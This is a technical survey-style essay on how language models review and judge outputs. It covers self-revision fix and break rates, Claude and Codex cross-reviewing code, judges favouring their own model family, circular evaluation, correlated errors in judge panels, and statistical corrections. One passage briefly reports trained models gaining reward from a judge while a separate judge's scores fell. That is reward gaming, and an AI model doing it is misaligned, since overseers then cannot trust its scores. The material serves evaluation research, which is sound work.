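Let $a$ be the share of drafts that are correct. The fix rate, $r$, is the share of wrong drafts that the review makes right, and the break rate, $h$, is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the resulting change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Zhang asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their own answers without any new information. Llama-3.1-8B, on school mathematics problems, and Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the larger model. Yet revision raised the smaller model's accuracy by 25.5 points from 17.4%, because it started with far more wrong answers to correct. The larger model started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points.

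A review breaks even when $a = r/(r+h)$, which is 86.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. A reviewer with the same two rates would improve a set of drafts that was 80% correct and worsen one that was 95% correct.

### Claude and Codex review each other's programs

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured both rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its coding tool, Codex). Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer was given the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to return either the original program or a complete corrected version. Hidden tests determined whether each program passed.

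| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% | 91.4% |

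The paper reports a "regression rate" that divides the number of broken programs by all 116 tasks. Only a passing draft can break, so a reviewer of weak drafts gets a lower rate simply because it had fewer programs to break. The table divides by the number of passing drafts instead.

The net pass rate hides some of what the reviewers did. When Claude reviewed its own drafts, three failing programs now passed and three working ones failed, so the pass rate stayed the same. A developer who already relies on the working programs might not consider the three fixes worth the three new failures.

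Claude's reviews also seem to add 18.1 points in one row and nothing in another, but most of that difference comes from the drafts. If Claude had fixed and broken its own drafts at the same rates as Codex's, the equation predicts a gain of only 1.3 points. For Codex, which gained 12.9 points, the same calculation predicts a loss of 1.1. The actual loss was 8.6, so Codex also did worse on Claude's drafts than its earlier rates predict. Chance may have contributed, since Claude left only ten failing drafts and Codex's two break rates (7% and 12%) aren't clearly different. Those ten failures were probably also on harder problems, and neither reviewer fixed more than three of them.

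Comparing the two reviewers on the same drafts avoids this difficulty. On Claude's drafts, the two reviews led to different outcomes for 14 tasks, and the version from Claude's review passed in 12 of them (p = 0.032 after correction for multiple comparisons). Claude was therefore the better reviewer of its own drafts.

Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review Codex and not the reverse. The final programs passed 89.7% of the time when Claude reviewed and 82.8% when Codex did, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096, or 0.144 after correction). There is better evidence that Claude's reviews improved Codex's drafts (corrected p = 0.001) and that Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse (corrected p = 0.046). Neither order beat Claude working alone, which passed 91.4% of the tasks and cost $0.23 per task, compared with $0.44 when Claude reviewed Codex.

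### Reviewing or solving again

Because the reviewer returned a whole program, it could have ignored the draft and solved the problem itself. Claude passed 91.4% of the tasks working alone and 89.7% when it reviewed Codex's drafts. Replacing every Codex draft with Claude's own solution would therefore have raised the pass rate slightly more than the review did, without any judging.

The final pass rate depended much more on the reviewer than on the writer. It was about 90% or 91% when Claude reviewed and 83% or 84% when Codex did. The equation helps explain this. If a reviewer's rates stay constant, each review multiplies the distance between the drafts' accuracy and the break-even point by $1 - r - h$. With Claude's rates on Codex's drafts, that factor is 0.15, so a single review would remove 85% of the distance, whatever the drafts' initial accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory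 for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows the same pattern over many rounds. In its experiment, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy always converged to the same value from different starting mixtures of right and wrong answers.

Codex did better when reviewing than on its first attempts, which passed 71.6% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating them. The draft or the extra time may have helped. Some fixes had little to do with programming. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test software from reading Codex's program.

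The reviewer was told to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. Codex replaced one working program with a different method that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex tends to rewrite drafts while Claude makes small repairs, but they didn't count rewrites, and their table lists their example of a careful repair by Claude as Codex reviewing itself. Asking the reviewer to accept or reject the draft before writing any code would show how much of the reviewer's value comes from judging.

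### Strong writers' mistakes are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, left out the rewriting step. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and each then judged solutions by all fifteen as right or wrong. Judges caught a smaller share of mistakes when the writer was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The similarity between the two Qwen models could explain part of that gap, but nearly all the judges showed the same decline.

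The researchers measured these rates on problems that every writer had got wrong at least once, which limits the effect of problem difficulty. They think weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models carry an early error through an otherwise consistent argument. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its finding that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one.

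The same reviewer can improve a weak writer's results much more than a strong writer's. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it considered wrong, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore treats the miss rate as a property of the writer and reviewer together, and recommends measuring it on the writer's own mistakes. It also explains why repeating a review can achieve so little. If $\alpha$ is the chance that the reviewer misses a particular mistake, the share of mistakes that survive $k$ reviews is

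$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k], \quad \text{not} \quad (\mathbb{E}[\alpha])^k$$

Suppose a reviewer always catches half of a writer's mistakes and never catches the other half. That second half remains after any number of reviews. If each review instead had an independent 50% chance of missing each mistake, ten reviews would miss only about one mistake in a thousand.

### Does a different model find different mistakes?

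A second model might catch what the first one always misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this and distinguished four ways in which a reviewer can be independent:

- **Context:** it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work.
- **Time:** it reviews the work once, with no memory of an earlier review.
- **Structure:** it isn't subordinate to the writer.
- **Model:** it is a different model from the writer.

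The experiment reused the 30 outputs and 150 planted errors from Song's earlier study of reviewing in a fresh conversation. It added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to the existing ones by Claude Opus 4.6, for a total of 900 sessions under ten conditions. Every review by a different model took place in a fresh conversation, so the experiment can't show whether changing the model would help a reviewer that had seen the original conversation.

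No single review by another model was significantly better than a review by Claude in a fresh conversation. With the same prompt, the F1 scores were 32.1 for GPT-5.4, 29.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.6 for Claude and 27.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the main result, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). But GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better second reviewer. It found 64 errors in the round that Song used, whereas Claude's three rounds found 56, 37 and 29, so any two Claude rounds include at least one that found 37 or fewer.

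Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a better test of what variety adds. On the 29 outputs without a failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference is 4.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the experiment doesn't show that using two different models is better than using the stronger reviewer twice.

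Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. In the main comparison, they found 85 errors between them, including 35 that both found. If their successes had been unrelated, both would have found about 24 of the same errors, and their combined total would have been 96. Different reviewers can still be useful, but adding their individual success rates would exaggerate the benefit.

A different reviewer can also make mistakes because of gaps in its own knowledge. A keyword search attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. Of these, 136 were claims that a tool or feature the writer had mentioned didn't exist.

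The measurements have weaknesses beyond the gaps in the records of Claude's reviews described earlier. A program decided which reported problems matched the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. GPT-5.4 could also read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so it may have contained the answer key, though none of GPT-5.4's reviews mentioned the key.

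More importantly, the earlier doubt about planted errors also applies here. Song also analysed existing verdicts on 900 responses from two older models, 649 of which contained the models' own mistakes. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of faulty responses caught by only 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This test used older reviewers and yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't contradict the main result, but it doesn't support extending that result to natural mistakes.

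### When the judge becomes part of the system

A model can also grade a system that it helped to build. In search engines, for example, ranking documents and evaluating the ranking both require estimating how relevant each document is. If one model does both jobs, the evaluation is circular because the system is rewarded for matching that model's own estimates.

The usual score for a ranking shows how this happens. If $g_i$ is the relevance grade of the document in position $i$, a common version of the score starts with

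$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

NDCG scores a ranking by adding up the documents' relevance grades, giving more weight to those near the top, and dividing by the highest possible total, so the maximum is 1. A system that sorts documents by the judge's own grades puts them in the best order according to that judge. If it has found the highly graded documents, it will score close to 1 even when the grades are wrong. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, and then finding that BM25 is perfect.

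Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, demonstrated the problem with 60 systems submitted to a 2024 retrieval competition. A language-model judge called Umbrela and human assessors ordered 92% of system pairs the same way. The researchers then used Umbrela to reorder each system's results and graded the new rankings with both Umbrela and the human labels. Agreement fell to 82% of pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels.

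The reordering improved the rankings by human standards, so using the judge inside the system was a good idea, but the evaluation had become unreliable. Circularity may not explain the whole fall in agreement, because reordering every system with the same judge also makes the systems more alike and therefore harder for any judge to tell apart. Grading the reordered results with an unrelated judge would help separate these effects.

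The evaluation can favour a system even when the judge and the ranker are different models. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared language models' rankings with those of an "oracle" that sorted the same documents by human relevance labels. These are some of the NDCG scores for the top ten results on 43 queries.

| Ranking method | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
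|---|---|---|
| Oracle sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, an older language-model ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The judge scored both language-model rankings above the oracle, the reverse of the human order. But the human score for the oracle is circular too, because the oracle sorted the documents by those same labels, so any mistakes in them would raise its score. A second set of human labels, which the oracle hadn't used, would give a fairer estimate of its advantage.

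Circularity can also arise when the same model writes the evaluation questions and helps produce the reports being evaluated. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, evaluated 59 sets of machine-written reports by checking whether they answered a list of important questions. Ten of the sets came from a system that had used Llama to write similar questions and build its reports around the answers. When Llama also wrote the evaluation questions, those ten received inflated scores. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.319 with one based on human-written questions, compared with 0.734 when Claude wrote the questions.

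That gap probably overstates the effect of circularity, because changing the model also changed the quality of the questions. It also depends on the reference ranking, which for both correlations came from a language model checking the reports against human questions. When people also did the checking, the rankings from Llama's and Claude's questions both had a correlation of 0.505 with the reference, although Claude's ordered the top systems better.

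Developers can create this problem without trying to cheat. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that it arises whenever they build a useful part of the evaluation into their system. Training also creates it, as does the preference leakage described earlier. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that when models were trained with judges that didn't reason before scoring, their rewards from those judges kept rising while their scores from a separate judge began to fall.

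Changing the judge for the final evaluation is a useful check. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) reports that its training method kept the highest average score when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5-mini as the evaluation judge. But two judges can share preferences. The University of New Hampshire page also argues that developers can eventually build any automatic evaluator, even a panel of judges, into their systems. It recommends comparing the judge with fresh human judgments of the current systems in every round of evaluation. Dietz and colleagues warn that models may have trained on published human labels, which makes older labels less suitable.

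## Experimental designs and corrections that separate a confound from quality

When Guey and Bougault compared authors with fresh readers, different models filled the two roles, so a difference in strictness between the models could have hidden an effect of authorship. A crossed design avoids this problem because every judge scores every writer's drafts in every setting. It takes more model calls, but it lets the experimenter separately estimate effects that a smaller design would mix together.

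### Two judges and two writers

The earlier model of a score had terms for quality, severity, setting and noise. A crossed design makes it possible to add two more:

$$s = q_i + b_j + c_k + g_{jw} + d_{jk} + \varepsilon$$

The new terms are $g_{jw}$, which is how much judge $j$ favours drafts by writer $w$ beyond their quality, and $d_{jk}$, which is how much setting $k$ affects judge $j$ in particular.

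Suppose models X and Y each write 40 drafts, and each then scores all 80 in fresh conversations. These are invented averages.

| Judge | X's drafts | Y's drafts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Y | 7.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

$$(8.0 - 6.8) - (7.1 - 6.7) = 0.8$$

Quality cancels because both judges scored the same drafts, and severity cancels because each bracket uses only one judge. The remaining 0.8 points are X's preference for its own drafts plus Y's preference for its own, and the table can't show how large each one is. If X's drafts are really 0.8 points better, each judge overrates its own by 0.4. If they are only 0.4 points better, X overrates its own by 0.8 and Y doesn't overrate its own at all. A third judge that wrote none of the drafts could help separate the two preferences if it favors neither writer.

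An interaction is also noisier than a single average because it combines four averages. With judges as variable as Yagubyan's, an interaction based on one score per cell would have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With 40 scores per cell, this would fall to about 0.19, not counting any variation from the choice of drafts.

Repeating the table with the drafts in a follow-up turn would show whether the setting affects one judge more than the other. The equation still has no term for a setting that makes a judge lenient only towards its own work. Khullar and colleagues found roughly that pattern with code, so an experimenter who expects it should add one.

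Even a precisely estimated interaction doesn't explain why the judges differ. Perhaps X prefers and writes short drafts, while Y prefers and writes long, detailed ones. Both could apply their standards consistently to every writer and still produce this table. Asking each model for both short and long drafts would test that explanation, and a gold label would show which standard is closer to what the developer wants. The scale's upper limit can also create an interaction, as it may have done with GPT-5's ratings of its own patches.

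### Comparing judges on the same writer

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran a crossed design with four families of open-weight models. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in all. An answer earned 1 point for winning in both orders and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order. The table shows average points.

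| Family | From its own family's judge | That judge's average for the other families | The other judges' average for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the first column of figures with the last keeps the writer fixed. On this comparison, the Qwen and Yi judges each favour their own family by 0.076, and the average across the four families is 0.067 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.084). Comparing the first two columns mixes bias with differences in answer quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so the Qwen judge looks strongly biased (0.160) and the Yi judge looks unbiased (−0.004).

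This comparison has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. A judge that separates good answers from bad ones more sharply will give a strong family more points than other judges do, even if it isn't biased toward any family. The Qwen judge flipped least often, on 42.1% of pairs, against 78.8% for Gemma. If sharpness is proportional to the share of pairs on which a judge doesn't flip, it accounts for about 0.025 of Qwen's 0.076 but only about 0.01 of the overall average, so most of the effect remains.

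Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against labels from two people who didn't know which model had written each answer. Adding these labels to the statistical model didn't reduce the family effect, but adding a measure of how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced it by 61%. This is consistent with judges favouring familiar text, though something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing.

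### Randomisation, blinding and placebos

Randomisation protects against differences that nobody thought to measure. For example, a company can update a model behind an online service without notice. An experimenter who runs every baseline prompt on Monday and every altered prompt on Tuesday could mistake that update for an effect of the prompt. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* by fixing a random schedule before the first call and spreading the conditions over 12 time blocks.

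Blinding hides the source of an output from whoever judges it, including human labellers. Soumik combined blinding with randomisation in a small test, asking people to choose between formatted and plain versions of 30 answers, in an order shuffled separately for each person. One volunteer picked "Response 1" every time. Because of the shuffling, those picks were split into 14 votes for the formatted version and 16 for the plain one. With a fixed order, the same careless clicking would have looked like a preference for the same version in all 30 pairs.

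A placebo condition divides the measured effect in two:

$$\text{altered} - \text{baseline} = (\text{altered} - \text{placebo}) + (\text{placebo} - \text{baseline})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the information added to the prompt, and the second is the effect of adding any text at all. Running the baseline twice shows how large either difference could be by chance. In the code-review experiment with model names, most of the apparent effect of a recognised name in English came from adding any text at all.

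A placebo can also test the analysis. Awuni and colleagues shuffled the family labels in their data and recalculated the bias. The bias was larger with the real labels than in 96.2% of the shuffles (p = 0.038). Four labels have only 24 possible arrangements, so this test could hardly give a much smaller p-value. Their main test, which shuffled separately within each prompt, gave p = 0.0002.

### Judging two identical answers

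Like Soumik in the test of position bias, Usami and colleagues showed judges two copies of the same text. They call a preference for either copy "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in darkness. They tested two Qwen models on 102 answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, using a neutral prompt and a strict one. Neither model ever preferred one copy to the other. Zero preferences in 102 answers is still consistent with a true rate of up to 2.9% at 95% confidence, assuming the answers are independent.

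A judge that always declares a tie would pass, so Usami and colleagues also paired each answer with one that the benchmark labels as worse. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B, which judged 102 pairs under each prompt.

| Prompt | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 82.4% |
| Strict | 0% | 58.8% |

The strict prompt made this judge much more likely to call a tie when one answer was better. The identical-answer test couldn't detect these mistaken ties.

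Llama-3.1-8B rated all 40 pairs of identical texts as ties. But it picked a winner in all 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and in 58 of them it chose the same position after the answers were swapped. It also picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two blank answers. Combining the blank comparisons with the 40 pairs of identical, non-blank texts would give a misleading failure rate of 67%.

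These results depend on the model, prompt and task. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b preferred one copy on two of the 102 RewardBench items, but on none of 96 programming items. A model can also do well on average but poorly in one area. Another Qwen model passed both tests on a further 485 items, yet under the strict prompt it chose the better answer in only 38% of comparisons about following precise instructions.

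### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a confound changes how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, an experimenter can measure those rates and correct for them. Suppose the judge's job is to flag faulty answers. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it leaves alone. If $\theta$ is the true share of faulty answers, then

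$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the true rate is 30%, it flags 41% of outputs, 27% correctly and 14% wrongly. The formula corrects the 41% to (0.41 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.21/0.7, or 30%.

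Now suppose a new setting lowers the sensitivity to 0.7. The judge then reports 35%, which the old calibration converts to 0.15/0.7, or about 21%. If a developer judged one system in the old setting and an equally faulty one in the new setting, the raw reports would differ by 6 points and the corrected ones by almost 9. The correction makes the confound worse here because it divides every difference by 0.7, which also magnifies random error.

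*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model judges and estimates the two rates from human labels. It also identifies when the corrected estimate varies less than one from the human labels alone, which depends on both the true rate and the judge's accuracy. The human labels need to cover each system and setting being compared. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of a strong writer's mistakes, so a sensitivity measured on a weak writer's drafts would be too high for a strong writer's.

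Human labels are expensive, and a small set gives only rough estimates of the judge's error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address this by restricting the error rates to a plausible range. They combine a small set of answers labelled by both people and the judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. Under that restriction, they then find the values of the sensitivity, the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) and $\theta$ that best explain both sets together.

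The range comes from the human-labelled answers. If the judge flagged 18 of 20 known faulty answers, the method's default setting would keep the sensitivity between about 0.78 and 0.94. More labels would narrow this range.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of rival methods. A version that calculated separate rates for each level of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

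However, wrong limits can cause bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues prove this for the case where the method uses fixed but incorrect error rates. The false-positive rate matters most when faults are rare. If 5% of answers are faulty, a small error in that rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the sensitivity. The method also can't correct for an outdated calibration. In the example above, a range of 0.78 to 0.94 would exclude the new sensitivity of 0.7.

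### Panels whose members share mistakes

Averaging several judges helps when their errors differ. If each judge favours its own model family, a balanced panel can cancel much of the bias. If every judge prefers longer answers, the panel will prefer them too. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

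The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the result was similar when the judges chose the better of two answers on RewardBench, where the panel was worth 1.99 votes and scored 92.7%, against 95.5% for its best member. (A developer would need gold labels to know which member that was.)

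Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Pairs from the same company had an average error correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation slightly.

Two unrelated judges will both tend to fail on a hard question, so difficulty explains some joint errors. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, try to remove this effect. For each pair among 18 models, they use the other 16 to estimate how hard each question is, then calculate how often the pair should both fail if their errors were otherwise unrelated. If two models each fail 10% of some easy questions, they should fail the same question about 1% of the time. If they do so 5%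 of the time, the excess is 4 percentage points. The first measure averages this excess, giving easy questions more weight. The second measures how much more often two models choose the same wrong option than the option's general appeal would predict.

Both measures correlated with a judge's tendency to endorse wrong answers from the other model (0.508 and 0.520 on multiple-choice questions). But Kuai and colleagues measured that tendency by precision, the share of approved answers that are correct, which also depends on the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. For example, if a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones regardless of which model wrote them, its precision would be 98% for a model that is right 90% of the time and 87% for one that is right 60% of the time. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences in the accuracy of the models being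 judged. The share of wrong answers that a judge approves would be a better measure.

The audit also proposes weighting judges' votes by accuracy and penalising shared errors, but the penalty added almost nothing. In a panel of three judges, majority voting was 84.7% accurate, weighting by accuracy alone was 88.1% accurate, and adding the penalty brought this to 88.2%. The case for weighting by accuracy is stronger. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates each judge's reliability without gold labels, and points out that treating unequal judges as equal can make a ranking more confidently wrong as data accumulates.

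*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from judges' shared preferences without gold labels. It looks for patterns in how the judges' scores vary together, and assumes that the strongest shared pattern is quality and that weaker ones are confounds, such as a preference for long answers. If the judges share a stronger preference for length than for quality, the method could mistake length for quality. When this is a concern, *CARE* suggests using a small set of human ratings to identify which pattern is quality.

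CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 datasets. The largest reduction was relative to majority voting, on a dataset where simply averaging the scores gave most of the improvement. The average error there was 0.851 for majority voting, 0.686 for averaging and 0.623 for CARE. On yes-or-no and preference tasks, one version of CARE beat every older method on five of six datasets. The other version, designed for continuous scores, did worse than majority voting on three of them. Fake citations shifted CARE's scores by an average of 0.23 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 0.33 for simple averaging.

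Kohli is more pessimistic and found that established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Kohli didn't test CARE, so the two results don't directly conflict. They suggest that a developer should compare any combined score with both a simple average and the best single judge.

### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik tested nine judging strategies, including an unmodified baseline. The main comparison used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, and the table shows how often each judge agreed with human verdicts. The swap strategy counts a pair as a tie if reversing the order of the answers changes the judge's choice.

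| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

If none of the strategies worked, about one of the 20 comparisons against the baseline would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The combined strategy's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash clearly survived the correction. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning survived in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler paired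 test (p = 0.004), so the paper counts three surviving gains in some places and two in others. Llama's gain from the combined strategy didn't survive in either analysis.

Results differed on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is misleadingly appealing. Swapping lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for Gemini Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama, and all three losses survived the correction. Much of the loss comes from the scoring rule. When the judge's verdict flips after the swap, the pair is recorded as a tie, which always counts as wrong on LLMBar, whereas a single call would be right about half the time. On MT-Bench, people had called 24% of the pairs ties, so declaring a tie was often correct. Step-by-step reasoning worked better on LLMBar, raising Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, a gain that also survived the correction.

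Closer agreement with people doesn't show that a strategy has removed a bias. Soumik also gave the judges the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. At baseline, Claude chose the Markdown version 68 percentage points more often than the plain one. Under the combined strategy, the difference rose to 73 points, even though Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench improved by 11.5 points.

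This preference was much weaker in people. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, because one of the annotators was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Where formatting isn't part of the task, converting every answer to the same format before judging removes this confound without relying on the judge to ignore it.

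## Comparing one judge with another

Soumik's results also show that a ranking of judges can change with the strategy used. With the baseline prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people most often and Claude Sonnet 4 least often. With the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Pro came last and Claude tied for second place. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the judge model altered more verdicts than changing the prompt or the reasoning effort.

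A developer who picks a judge because it ranks highly on a benchmark relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The benchmark's labels are right.
2. Its metric measures what the developer needs.
3. Its setting (the tasks, the prompt and the writers being judged) matches the one in which the judge will work.
4. Where the setting differs, the difference affects every judge equally.

If the settings matched exactly, the developer wouldn't need the fourth premise. They rarely do, so the argument usually depends on it.

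### Errors in the labels

Random errors in the labels have little effect on how judges rank. If 10% of the labels on a two-way choice are wrong at random, a judge that is right 95% of the time will agree with 86% of the labels, and one that is right 90% of the time will agree with 82%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the order stays the same.

Systematic errors in the labels can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose annotators mislabel 10 of 100 pairs because they prefer longer answers. Judge X picks the better answer in all 100 pairs, so it agrees with 90 labels. Judge Y shares the annotators' preference, makes the same 10 mistakes and five others, and agrees with 95.

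Agreement between people gives a rough idea of how finely a set of labels can separate good judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares agreement between people with the best judge's agreement with people, correcting both for chance. On PandaLM, a broad set of answer pairs, people scored 0.920 and the best judge scored 0.753, so a better judge could still score higher. On 200 answers to technical questions, people scored only 0.562 and the best judge scored 0.620. A judge that scored 0.65 on those answers might be more accurate, or might just share more of the annotators' habits.

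### What 85% agreement can mean

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If a judge and a person each pass or fail the same 100 outputs, a kappa of 1 means they agree on every output, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

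| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 75 | 8 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 10 |

The judge and the person agree on 85 of the 100 outputs. The judge passes 83% and the person passes 82%, so chance agreement is 0.83 × 0.82 + 0.17 × 0.18, or 0.711. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.711)/(1 − 0.711), or 0.48. The judge fails only 10 of the 18 outputs that the person fails. A judge that passed everything would agree with the person 82% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

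Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main measure of a judge. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, and on MT-Bench every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one in three because a verdict can be A, B or a tie. But at that level of chance agreement, a judge with 85% raw agreement would have a kappa of 0.78, well above the 0.48 they report for such a judge.

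Ties probably explain most of the difference between raw agreement and kappa. Raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. In Soumik's sample of MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs ties. A judge that never declared a tie and agreed with people on 85% of the other pairs would agree on about 65% of all pairs, for a kappa of about 0.43. That is within the 0.376 to 0.511 range that Norman and colleagues found. The choice of metric also changes the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 came sixth on MT-Bench by raw agreement but 13th by kappa.

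Kappa also depends on how common faults are. A judge that correctly labels 90% of faulty outputs and 90% of sound ones has a kappa of 0.80 when half the outputs are faulty, but only 0.43 when 5% are. Its kappa could therefore differ between two benchmarks even if its error rates were the same.

### Choosing a metric for the job

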